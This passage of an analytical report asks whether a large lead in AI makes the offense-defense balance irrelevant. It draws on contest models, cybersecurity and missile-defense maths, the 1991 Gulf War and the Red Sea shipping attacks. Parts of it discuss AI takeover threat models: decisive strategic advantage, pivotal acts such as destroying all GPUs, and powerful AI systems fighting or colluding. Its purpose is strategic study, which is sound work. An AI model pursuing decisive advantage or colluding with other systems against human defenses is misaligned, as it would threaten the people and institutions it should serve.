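# Does a Large Enough AI Lead Make the Offense–Defense Balance Irrelevant?

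## The claim and the terms it uses

In the study of war, the offense–defense balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs, relative to the defender, for an attack to succeed. Strategists have argued about it for nearly fifty years, first over armies and nuclear missiles and lately over AI and biotechnology. Debates about advanced AI also consider two other variables, the size of the front-runner's lead and the speed at which AI improves. Some arguments in those debates suggest that an actor far enough ahead in AI could block or forestall any attack, whether the available technology favours attackers or defenders. The balance would then matter mainly when leads are small.

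In this report, the leader is the state, company or coalition with the most capable AI, and a weaker actor is anyone behind it, from a rival great power to a handful of people. An example of defense is the leader shooting down ten thousand cheap drones that a weaker state has sent against its power stations. Each drone costs far less than the missile that brings it down, which favours the attacker, but the leader can afford the exchange because its automated factories have made a hundred thousand missiles. Preemption means stopping an attack before its launch, by force, sabotage, arrest or denial of materials. For example, a dozen people might set out to make a pathogen for which there is no vaccine, and nothing would protect the population once it was released. The leader's AI systems notice an odd pattern in orders for laboratory equipment, and the police arrest the group before it has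 grown anything. Strategists often use "preemption" only for stopping an attack that is about to happen, but here it also covers much earlier action, including this arrest and much of what an AI leader might do.

The claim is hard to refute when stated this loosely, because "far enough ahead" can always mean "as far ahead as it takes". It has content only if AI could plausibly give someone a lead that large, and if the lead would last long enough to use.

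### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition of the offense–defense balance in a 1978 article on how one state's search for security makes others less secure. The offense has the advantage, he wrote, when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. On the Western Front in the First World War, the defense had the advantage, and Britain and France found it very hard to push Germany out of France. Jervis also separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack.

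His wording suits armies, but it fits badly when the attacker wants to cause damage rather than control territory, as with someone who releases a pathogen or shuts down a power grid. A ratio of costs works better for such attacks. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) proposed a cost ratio in response to critics who complained that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. It compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An essay from the blog The Course Correct removes territory from the definition and divides the attacker's cost of carrying out an attack by the defender's cost of protecting its interests against it. The defender has the advantage when this ratio, *b*, is above 1.

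In the essay's invented example, a country on the plains wants to seize half of a mountainous neighbour. The invasion would cost it three times what the neighbour must spend to prevent it, so *b* is 3. If the invader wants the whole neighbour, whose small population cannot cover all of its land, *b* drops to 1. Against a third country with a long, exposed coast, *b* is 0.5. So *b* describes a particular attack by a particular attacker, and "the" balance in AI or in biology is shorthand for some average of cases that may differ a lot.

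It also changes when the two sides swap roles. If the mountain country attacks, it has to spend only a sixth of what the plains country must spend on defense, so *b* is one sixth in that direction. Multiplying the two figures gives a "compound" balance of one half, a measure the essay takes from Glaser and Kaufmann. Because it is below 1, both countries have some reason to strike first, even though the mountain country can defend itself cheaply.

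This matters for the claim because a leader that preempts is the attacker. Shooting down a missile pits the leader's defenses against the weaker actor's offense. Destroying the missile factory a year earlier pits the leader's offense against whatever protects the factory, which may be a hundred metres of rock or just its secret location. A leader may be safe by one route and have no hope of success by the other, so anyone arguing that the balance doesn't matter has to specify which balance they mean.

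The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending on a given weapon. It is narrower than *b*, which covers the whole attack rather than one weapon against one countermeasure. If a $50,000 interceptor destroys a $10,000 rocket, the defender spends five dollars for every dollar of rocket. Even at that ratio, the defender may do well overall if it can ignore the rockets heading for empty fields, or bomb the launchers.

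The balance *b* also changes as spending grows. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment favours the offense when investment is low and the defense when it is high enough. If real conflicts behave like this, AI could shift the balance by making far more effort available, and the three variables are less separate than they look. However, the models concern investment in the conflict as a whole, and it is not obvious what happens when only one side's investment grows.

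### Leads, takeoff and decisive advantage

People measure a lead either as a length of time or as a ratio of capability. Takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the research, determines how large a ratio a given lead in time produces. If capability doubles every six months, a company six months ahead of its rival is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the company 64 times as capable. The ratio that matters in a conflict is that of usable capability, written *L*. For example, a trained model doesn't protect the leader's power grid until the leader puts it to work on that.

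The philosopher Nick Bostrom built his account of an AI race on this conversion. He calls the prize a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits the phrase to his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and finds precursors in the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design still better machines, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea in the 1990s.

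Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, sets out the argument that a project gains a decisive advantage if its lead over competitors becomes big enough, and that a faster takeoff makes the lead bigger. In some past technological races, the front-runner was a few months to a few years ahead, which is not much in a slow transition. But if growth accelerates, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the first one reaches superintelligence, so even two overlapping takeoffs can leave one clear winner. The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether a government regulates the winner or confiscates its gains, how easy it is to stay ahead, and whether AI solves the problem of keeping subordinates loyal. Grace does not list the offense–defense balance among these factors, and an advantage large enough to rule the world seems to make it irrelevant.

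Historical examples of a decisive technological lead are disputed, and even a very large lead in a single weapon need not be decisive. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that the victories owed much to epidemics and large numbers of local allies. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing a few cities.

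Grace's page also includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A project with a hundred times the money would need only a hundredth of that jump, and a commenter objected that a group could beat the world's armies without outproducing its whole economy. Even with both adjustments, Christiano is right that the lead has to be measured against all the resources others can use against it, which are ordinarily large.

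EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, perhaps requiring that no existing or future attack can unseat the winner. A weaker actor who wrecks civilisation and dies in the process has no decisive strategic advantage. Unlike Bostrom's definition, the claim about the balance does not require the leader to rule anyone, but it does require the leader to be safe from actors who have no hope of ruling.

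### Acting first, and where the claim comes from

Bostrom's advantage is a capacity, and much of the later argument is about using it early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI may kill everyone, uses "pivotal act" for a single large action that stops other people from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. *Pivotal act intentions* describes the programme as one team forcibly shutting down every other project. It argues that the case for doing this is flawed and that the programme damages the institutions that adopt it. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects such an act to be risky or bloody if takeoff is slow.

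In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict that suggest the necessity of a preemptive pivotal act*, Eli Tyre calls conflict "offense dominant" when attacking is easier than defending, and "intelligence-advantage dominant" when a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a large disadvantage in material. Suppose two AIs each have a fleet of drones, and one AI is 50% smarter. Conflict between them is intelligence-advantage dominant if the less intelligent AI would need a thousand times as many drones to be an even match, but not if a few more would be enough.

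Tyre also makes cost a condition. He considers nuclear weapons strongly offense dominant, yet only about nine states have them because they require scarce uranium and a complicated programme, which makes a ban partly enforceable. Yudkowsky's favourite imagined weapon, self-replicating nanotechnology that an AI orders by email for a few hundred dollars, has no such requirements for a ban to target. Tyre concludes that a pivotal act looks necessary if conflict between powerful AI systems settles on a weapon that is either offense dominant or intelligence-advantage dominant, and that someone can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly.

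Because that condition contains an "or", Tyre's verdict is the same whether offense or defense has the advantage, provided conflict rewards intelligence strongly enough and the weapons are cheap. On his account, a balance that favours defense also protects everyone else only while the gap between the strongest AI system and the second best is small. If his conditions failed, he writes, many reasonably aligned AI systems could build defenses that defeat even the strongest system in the world, so long as it is not too far ahead of the second best and the systems don't collude.

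But in Tyre's scenario the system far ahead is the attacker. The claim makes it the defender, and that change needs its own argument. An attacker chooses the avenue of attack and the defender has to meet it there, so the attacker needs only one avenue on which the offense wins. Tyre calls this adverse selection. In terms of *b*, the defender faces the lowest value among the available avenues. Superior intelligence helps an attacker exploit this choice more directly than it helps a defender deny it to everyone else.

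A reader objected to Tyre that by this logic Russia should have crushed Ukraine easily, since it too could choose among many avenues of attack. German submarines in the First World War also had the upper hand over Allied shipping, yet Germany lost the war. Tyre is unsure what to make of this. Part of his reply is that aggressors mostly want to take things and seldom want to annihilate, and that Russia does have weapons that could destroy Ukraine. That seems right, so the objection gives more reassurance about conquest than about destructive attack, which is harder for a leader to guard against.

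Neither Bostrom nor Tyre states outright that a large lead makes the offense–defense balance irrelevant. The claim combines two of their ideas with an assumption that neither of them makes. Bostrom's idea is that a fast takeoff can turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority. Tyre observes that his own argument depends on the balance when gaps are small. The added assumption is that what holds for a leader who attacks also holds for a leader who only wants to prevent attacks.

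### What "irrelevant" could mean

"Irrelevant" could mean at least three things: that the offense–defense balance doesn't affect who prevails in the end, that it doesn't affect whether catastrophic harm occurs along the way, or that it doesn't affect which strategy the leader should choose.

A hypothetical war shows how much the readings about victory and about harm can differ. A leader's neighbour has spent $20 million on 2,000 rockets at $10,000 each. The leader can spend fifty times as much, $1 billion, on air defense, and its army will overrun the launch sites within a month whether or not the rockets are stopped. If stopping a rocket costs $5,000 (*b* = 2), the leader stops all of them for $10 million. If stopping one costs $1 million (*b* = 0.01), the leader runs out of money after stopping 1,000, and the other 1,000 land on its cities. The leader wins the war in both cases. Someone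 who holds the claim can fairly answer that the lead was too small, since $2 billion would have stopped every rocket, but then the size of the lead required depends on the balance.

The choice of strategy can depend on the balance even when the outcome does not. If the leader can also seize the launch sites before the first rocket flies, it can prevent all harm whatever interception costs. But it can rely on its defenses and leave the neighbour alone only if interception is cheap. If interception is expensive, it has to invade a country that has not yet attacked anyone. These policies carry different risks of error and escalation, and the choice between them depends on *b*.

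Bostrom's definition concerns who prevails, while most of the worry about engineered pathogens or hostile AI concerns harm. A government deciding what to fund cares about strategy, where the claim would change the most. If the claim held for strategy, a planner who expected a large lead could ignore the offense–defense balance, which is probably the hardest of the three variables to forecast. Tyre thinks that each new generation of AI systems could open new technologies within months and reset the balance each time. The planner would also have less reason to fund defensive acceleration, a programme associated with the software developer Vitalik Buterin that aims to speed up technologies that favour defenders, and more reason to spend the money on staying ahead. If the claim is false, a planner who relies on it may well lose cities even while keeping the lead.

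The first two cases are wars in which one side had far better technology, Iraq in 1991 and the Red Sea since 2023. The others are nuclear retaliation, AI-enabled cyberattack, engineered pandemics, small groups of plotters, and rival or hostile AI systems. The cases test whether a lead that someone has had, or could plausibly get, keeps the harm below catastrophe when the balance favours the attacker. They also test whether the leader can do this by defending or only by striking first.

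## How large a lead cancels the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann distinguish the offense–defense balance from relative power. The balance is a ratio of costs, power is what each side can spend, and the outcome of an attack depends on both. A rich state can therefore conquer a poor one even when attacking is expensive. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, likewise treats the two as separate inputs to a state's ability to carry out a given mission in a given place. He also reports that some scholars, because the ratio is hard to measure, instead count attackers' casualties per defender or per unit of conquered territory. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust any single value of *b*, but it is less of an obstacle to calculating how large a lead the leader would need at each value.

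### The threshold

Suppose the weaker actor has one unit of resources for the conflict and the leader has *L* units. If the leader attacks, the weaker actor puts its unit into defense, and by the definition of *b* the leader needs *b* units to overcome it. So the leader's attack succeeds when *L* > *b*. If the weaker actor attacks, its one unit can overcome a defense of 1/*b* units, so the leader's defense holds when *L* > 1/*b*.

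The leader can do both when *L* exceeds *b* and 1/*b*, or equivalently when ln *L* > |ln *b*|, where ln is the natural logarithm. The absolute value of the logarithm measures how far a ratio is from 1, so *b* = 3 and *b* = 1/3 are equally lopsided. A lead therefore cancels the balance when it is more lopsided than the balance, whichever side the balance favours.

At *b* = 3, the leader needs more than three times the weaker actor's resources to conquer it, but could defend itself with only slightly more than a third of the weaker actor's resources. At *b* = 1/100, almost anyone can win by attacking, and the leader needs a hundredfold lead to defend itself. In the rocket war described earlier, the leader faced this balance with only fifty times its neighbour's budget, so it could afford to stop only half of the rockets.

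With a single *b*, any leader has some way to be safe. Its defense holds if *b* is above 1, and its attack succeeds if *b* is below 1. But at *b* = 1/100 and *L* = 50, the weaker actor's attack would also succeed, so the leader is safe only if it strikes first and leaves the weaker actor unable to strike back.

A single *b* is also unrealistic, because the two sides usually want different things. Suppose the leader would have to conquer a mountainous country to disarm it, while that country only wants to wreck the leader's power stations with drones. For illustration, suppose the balance is 50 for the conquest and 1/100 for the drone attack. A leader with 20 times the country's resources can neither conquer it nor protect its own power stations. With 60 times, it can conquer the country but still can't protect the stations, and with more than 100 times, it can do both.

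A leader that cares only about safety needs just one of these routes, so its threshold is the smaller number, 50, provided the conquest disarms the country before the drones take off. If some drones would still fly, winning the ground war doesn't prevent the damage, and the threshold goes back to 100. A leader that wants to choose its strategy without thinking about the balance needs the larger number in any case.

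The lowest *b* among the attacks open to the weaker actor may be zero, meaning that no amount of spending on defense stops that attack. An example is a pathogen that spreads easily and for which nobody can make a vaccine or treatment. As *b* approaches zero, 1/*b* grows without limit, so at zero no finite lead is enough for defense. The leader then depends entirely on preemption, which has its own offense–defense balance and may require little spending or have almost no chance of success.

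AI could make a defense possible where there was none, or make an existing one cheaper, as with interceptors. Whether that counts as a better balance or a larger lead is partly a matter of definition. If everyone can buy the cheaper interceptor, it is natural to say that the balance, *b*, has risen, and if only the leader can, that the lead, *L*, has. Defense requires *b* times *L* to exceed 1, and the product is the same either way. But if *b* is zero, the product stays zero however large *L* becomes, so defense is possible only if the balance itself changes.

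### Many attackers

In this model, the side with enough resources always wins. In reality, a weak attacker sometimes gets lucky, and luck matters more when there are many attackers. Economists model this with a contest success function, which gives each player's probability of winning based on all the players' efforts (Skaperdas 1996, *Contest success functions*). *The theory of contests* uses a simple version for two parties, in which each side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by the total. If an attacker puts in 1 unit of effort and the leader puts in *L* units, the attacker succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *L*).

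Suppose the leader has a lead of 1,000 over each of 1,000 independent attackers, and each attacker tries once. Each has about a one-in-1,000 chance of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1,000/1,001) to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. To push that below 1%, the leader has to cut each attacker's chance to about one in 100,000, which requires a lead near 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the required lead is the number of attackers divided by the risk the leader will accept that at least one succeeds.

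This calculation sets *b* at 1, so that a dollar of defense cancels a dollar of attack. For other values, each unit of the leader's effort counts *b* times, and the attacker's chance of success becomes 1/(1 + *bL*). If *b* is 100, a lead of 1,000 keeps the total risk at about 1%. If *b* is 1/100, the leader needs a lead of 10 million for the same risk. At the earlier threshold, *L* = 1/*b*, a single attacker's chance is exactly one half, which is far too high if the attack would kill millions of people. In this model, a larger lead can make up for a worse balance, but the balance always matters because halving *b* doubles the lead needed to keep the risk the same.

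Governments already have leads larger than 100,000 over small groups, at least in money, although a lead that size between states sounds absurd. A state that spends $100 billion a year on security has a million times the budget of a group with $100,000. But most of that money has no bearing on the group, and the group can choose an attack with a low *b*.

Independence is the assumption that matters most. If all 1,000 attackers used the same method and succeeded or failed together, the chance of any success would be only about 0.1%, but a success would mean 1,000 successful attacks at once. People who ask the same AI model for the same plan probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. The calculation also assumes that every attacker meets the leader's whole defense. That is true of a software patch, which protects every computer that installs it, but not of a guard,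 who can stand at only one door. If the leader had to divide its resources equally among the 1,000 attackers, it would need a lead of about 100 million to keep the risk at 1%. However, the calculation may overstate the risk because it ignores deterrence, which might keep some of the 1,000 from attacking.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad 2007) studies a related problem, in which a defender must hold many fronts and an attacker needs to win only one. When there are enough fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if the defense has an advantage at each of them, and defenders sometimes surrender without a fight. Payoffs in contest models usually subtract the effort spent, so a zero payoff means that fighting gains the defender nothing overall, even if the defense sometimes succeeds. A leader with so many resources that the effort hardly mattered would be better off, but it would still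 have to cover every front.

These results also depend on the form of the contest success function. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* contrasts the ratio form with a logistic form, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources. In the logistic form, the attacker's odds shrink exponentially as the gap widens. If each extra unit of the leader's resources cut the odds by a tenth (an illustrative guess), a lead of about 110 would keep the chance that any of 1,000 attackers succeeds below 1%, while the ratio form requires a lead of 100,000. Skaperdas derives both forms from sets of axioms, so theory alone does not settle which to use. The ratio form seems safer for attacks that depend on a lucky find, such as one unlocked door, because even a rich defender can overlook a door.

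### Why months and ratios come apart

A lead in months converts to a capability ratio, *L* = 2^(lead / doubling time). For example, a company 8 months ahead has an *L* of 4 if capability doubles every 4 months and 16 if it doubles every 2. If only the ratio mattered, the length of the lead and the speed of takeoff would reduce to one variable, and a company 4 months ahead with a 2-month doubling time would be exactly as well placed as one 8 months ahead with a 4-month doubling time.

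But some defenses take a fixed amount of calendar time. Utilities have to order and install new equipment, and vaccines have to go through trials and production. Suppose a defense takes 11 months to install, and the leader starts on the day its AI first makes the attack possible. Attackers get equivalent AI 8 months later, perhaps because someone has released a comparable model for anyone to download. The leader is then exposed for 3 months, whether its lead amounts to a ratio of 4 or 16.

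A faster takeoff can make matters worse. By the time the defense is ready, the attackers have had 3 months to improve on the AI it was designed to withstand. Their AI is then about 1.7 times as capable as that one if capability doubles every 4 months, and 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every 2. The leader's ratio is four times as large with the faster doubling, but its new defense is more likely to be out of date by the time it is ready.

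Defending therefore requires two things: a large enough ratio and a lead at least as many months long as the installation takes. The leader can make the second requirement easier to meet by keeping its best model secret for longer or by starting work before the dangerous capability arrives. AI can also shorten the installation where the slow part is planning or programming. Lead and takeoff speed can be treated as one variable only where installation time isn't a constraint, as with a patch that goes out overnight. Delay may be less of a problem for preemption, since the police can arrest a group in a day, though they have to find it first.

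### When both sides grow

All of this assumes that *b* is constant for a given attack, which may not be true. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe point out that doubling a defense often does not double what an attacker needs to overcome it. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, it may need more than $6 million, or less, to overcome a $2 million one. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as hard to overcome as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications in 1940, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

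Their simplest example is software. In their model, a zero day is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose the defender's software has *N* flaws, and the attacker puts *A* units of effort into looking for them while the defender puts in *D*. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Each side finds a random set of flaws, independent of the other side's. No new flaws appear during the search, and the number each side finds rises in proportion to its effort until it has found them all.

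The attacker then finds *A* flaws. The defender misses a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all flaws, so on average it misses the same fraction of the attacker's. The expected number of zero days is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*, as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 0.9 zero days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Equal growth in effort therefore favours offense until each side has found half of the flaws, and defense after that.

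Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where space along the border runs out just as the supply of flaws does. The defender spreads its forces evenly along the border because it doesn't know where the attack will come, and the attacker concentrates on a few points. In an example with ten possible points of attack, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and no more than one unit of force fits at any point. By their formula, 1.2 units break through when each side has 2 or 3 units in total, 0.8 when each has 4, and none when each has 5.

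This result is about scale, with the ratio between the two sides held constant, whereas the claim about AI leads is about the ratio. In the software model, if the attacker's effort stays at 2 while the defender's rises from 2 to 8, expected zero days fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and extra effort by the defender alone never helps the attacker. If instead both sides grow while the defender keeps a fourfold lead, expected zero days rise from about 0.2 to about 0.6 before they fall to zero, so a leader can keep its lead and still become less safe for a while.

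Scale also determines how large a lead the leader needs. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and the leader wants to leave the attacker with only one zero day on average.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the leader must find | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | about 1 |

If an attacker finds only two flaws, the leader must search half the program to eliminate one of them, but it needs almost no lead when both sides find nearly every flaw. If AI multiplied both sides' efforts enough, it could therefore help defenders more than a wide lead at today's level of effort would.

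That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, which would make searching for flaws nearly useless as a defense. In the model, this holds when both sides find only a few of the flaws, but not when they find most. Defenders do better than in the model if AI tools tend to find the same flaws. They do worse if they introduce new flaws faster than they find old ones, or if they are slow to fix the flaws they find.

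Growth on both sides eventually favours defense if the defender can cover every avenue of attack and covering an avenue fully closes it to the attacker. Defense might also win eventually without these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense could ever cover every avenue, because interceptors launched in great numbers would get in one another's way. In their formula, the expected number of hits is the number of missiles, times the chance that an unopposed missile hits its target, times the chance that every interceptor sent against it misses. Suppose each interceptor works 70% of the time and every missile that gets through hits. If the attacker fires 100 missiles and the defender fires 200 interceptors, about 9 missiles hit. If both sides double their numbers, about 18 hit, and the damage keeps rising as both sides keep doubling.

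A lead helps the defender much more here than scale does. With 800 interceptors against the same 100 missiles, or eight per missile, the expected number of hits is below 0.01. But this illustrative figure assumes that each interceptor misses independently of the others. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all eight, in which case adding more of the same interceptors doesn't help. Swarms of defensive drones might do better than missiles because they can hover and coordinate, although Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain. They leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, so it would be rash to assume that growth eventually favours defense in those cases.

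The result also doesn't cover new kinds of weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish building more of an existing weapon, as Britain and Germany did with dreadnought battleships, from introducing the first dreadnought. They expect the effects of adding more of an existing weapon to be easier to forecast. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense. An AI leader would probably gain both more weapons and new ones, and nobody, including the leader, would know *b* for a new weapon in advance.

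### Turning an AI lead into resources

The *L* in these calculations is usable capability, so a lead in AI counts only once it has been turned into usable capability. Suppose two states have equal budgets, and an interceptor costs each of them $100, of which $20 is design work that AI can do and $80 is metal, explosives and factory time. If the leader's AI does the design work at a sixteenth of the cost, each interceptor costs the leader about $81, and a sixteenfold lead in AI gives it only 1.23 times as many interceptors. Even if the design work were free, it could buy only 1.25 times as many. The lead in interceptors could grow far larger once AI also ran the mines and factories, but the leader would have to build those first, which would take time.

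The step from a lead in AI to a lead in defense may be the weakest in the argument for the claim. People who expect a fast takeoff tend to measure leads in the abilities of AI models, where ratios grow quickly, but many of the attacks that worry them involve physical defenses, where ratios grow more slowly. The two kinds of lead are closer in cybersecurity, because much of the defensive work is software. Blagden adds that a state's power for any one purpose is what remains after other political, economic and social demands on its resources. A leader that also uses its AI to run its hospitals and economy cannot use all of it for defense.

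Wars between states and much weaker opponents show how large the loss can be. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied 197 asymmetric conflicts between 1800 and 1998, according to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The weaker side won nearly a third of them, and it won more often after 1950. These figures measure who won, not whether the stronger side protected its own cities, but they show that the difference in size between two opponents is a poor estimate of *L*. A great power may keep most of its forces out of a war over something it can do without.

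## Two wars with a wide technological gap: Iraq in 1991 and the Red Sea since 2023

The Gulf War of 1991 supports the claim better than most wars between unequal opponents. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out with remarkably few losses of its own. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this war to show how much a lead in superintelligence could matter in battle.

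Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, Aschenbrenner writes. The Coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had ample time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's manpower against such positions. But the ground war took only 100 hours. The Coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. If the usual rule about manpower is right, Iraq had a defensive advantage of at least three to one, and the Coalition's technological lead was large enough to cancel it.

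Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the Coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. This depends on how quickly AI accelerates military progress. If it compresses a century of progress into less than a decade, as he predicts, each year of lead would equal more than ten years at the ordinary pace, and a leader two or three years ahead would have at least the Coalition's advantage. The leader would still have to turn its designs into weapons, which he expects robot factories to do quickly.

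### Technology and Iraqi mistakes

The defense analyst Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone did not produce this result, which he agrees was extraordinary. By his count, 240 of the 795,000 Coalition troops died, fewer than one in 3,000 and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. But he notes that the Coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in several of the main battles.

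Bombing cannot explain the low losses, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of it. Between 600 and 2,000 of them fought back, and even 600 is more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The quality of American tanks doesn't explain the low losses either. The US Marines mostly drove a 1960s model without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the modern M1A1 almost always lost to a skilled mock enemy with simulated T-72s, the Soviet tank used by some of Iraq's best units.

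Biddle attributes the outcome to a combination of very good weapons, skilled users and an enemy that made basic mistakes. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, 9 American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Iraq's Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. On the flat desert, attackers could see the piles from thousands of metres away and knew where to aim, and American shells went straight through the sand. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air attack, crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty when the first shells arrived.

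Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation and reran it with some conditions changed. In the real battle, the American regiment had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change to the historical battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqi outposts give warning | about 2 |
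| Iraqis do both | almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

With American technology and skill unchanged, correcting both mistakes raised American losses about 25-fold and cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. Correcting only one made little difference, because the Americans could still exploit the other. Good thermal sights are of little use against a tank that stays below ground level until the attacker is close. Biddle concludes that technology is a "wedge" that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but does much less to separate two skilled ones.

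This is a simulation of one battle in a flat desert, and losing 50 vehicles is far from losing the war. Biddle predicts that competent Iraqis would have inflicted heavy casualties, not that they would have won. His argument is therefore compatible with the idea that the technological lead decided who won, but it undermines the idea that a lead this large guarantees victory with few casualties.

If Aschenbrenner is right, a leader with the equivalent of a 20-year lead could expect to destroy a rival's forces quickly and with few losses, however well they fought. On Biddle's reading, the same leader should expect a costly war unless the rival blunders, and it cannot know beforehand whether the rival will. Both Iraqi mistakes were also easy to correct, since tank crews only needed to dig and outposts only needed to send a one-word radio message. A weaker actor could get that sort of advice even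 from an AI well behind the leader's, so AI might remove the errors that made 1991 so one-sided.

A much larger lead could have the opposite effect. Biddle found that the better the attacker's weapons are, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. An AI far beyond anything the defender has might find openings in a defense that any human general would call flawless. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that modest leads are decisive, but a weaker reason to doubt that enormous leads are.

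### Protecting ships from the Houthis

After the Gulf War, American air campaigns in the Balkans encouraged the view that the United States could achieve its goals largely from the air. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* notes that this view survived even though local forces had also been fighting on the ground. The fighting in the Red Sea was a harder test of that view.

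The Houthis are an armed movement, supported by Iran, that controls Yemen's capital and most of its Red Sea coast. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships near Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and said they would continue until Israel stopped its military operations in Gaza. The United States set up a naval protection force in December. In January 2024 the United States and Britain began bombing Houthi targets, hitting more than 60 on the first day.

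The warships defended themselves and their immediate surroundings well. In October 2023, before the attacks on shipping began, the destroyer USS Carney shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones on their way to Israel, and no Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship in the next year and a half. A common type of interceptor costs roughly $2 million, while the cheapest Houthi drones cost a few thousand dollars, so the cost-exchange ratio was in the hundreds for the worst pairings. The US could afford this, and it is sensible to spend $2 million to save a ship worth $100 million. But interception rates only cover weapons that come within a warship's reach, and most merchant ships sailed without a warship nearby.

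The Houthis attacked 178 ships over two years, according to Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, an organisation that monitors wars. Four sank, and nine sailors died. About 98% stayed afloat, close to the 99% interception rate that Aschenbrenner cites for Israel's defense against some 300 Iranian missiles, a second example he gives of a decisive lead. Yet traffic through the strait had already fallen from about 75 ships a day to about 31 by January 2024, before the Houthis had sunk any ships.

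A few hits can empty a shipping lane because a detour costs little compared with the value of a ship. Suppose a ship and its cargo are worth $100 million, and sailing around Africa costs an extra $1 million. The owner does better to take the detour once the chance of losing the ship exceeds 1%. To keep the lane open, the defender has to hold the risk below 1% and convince owners and insurers that it will stay there.

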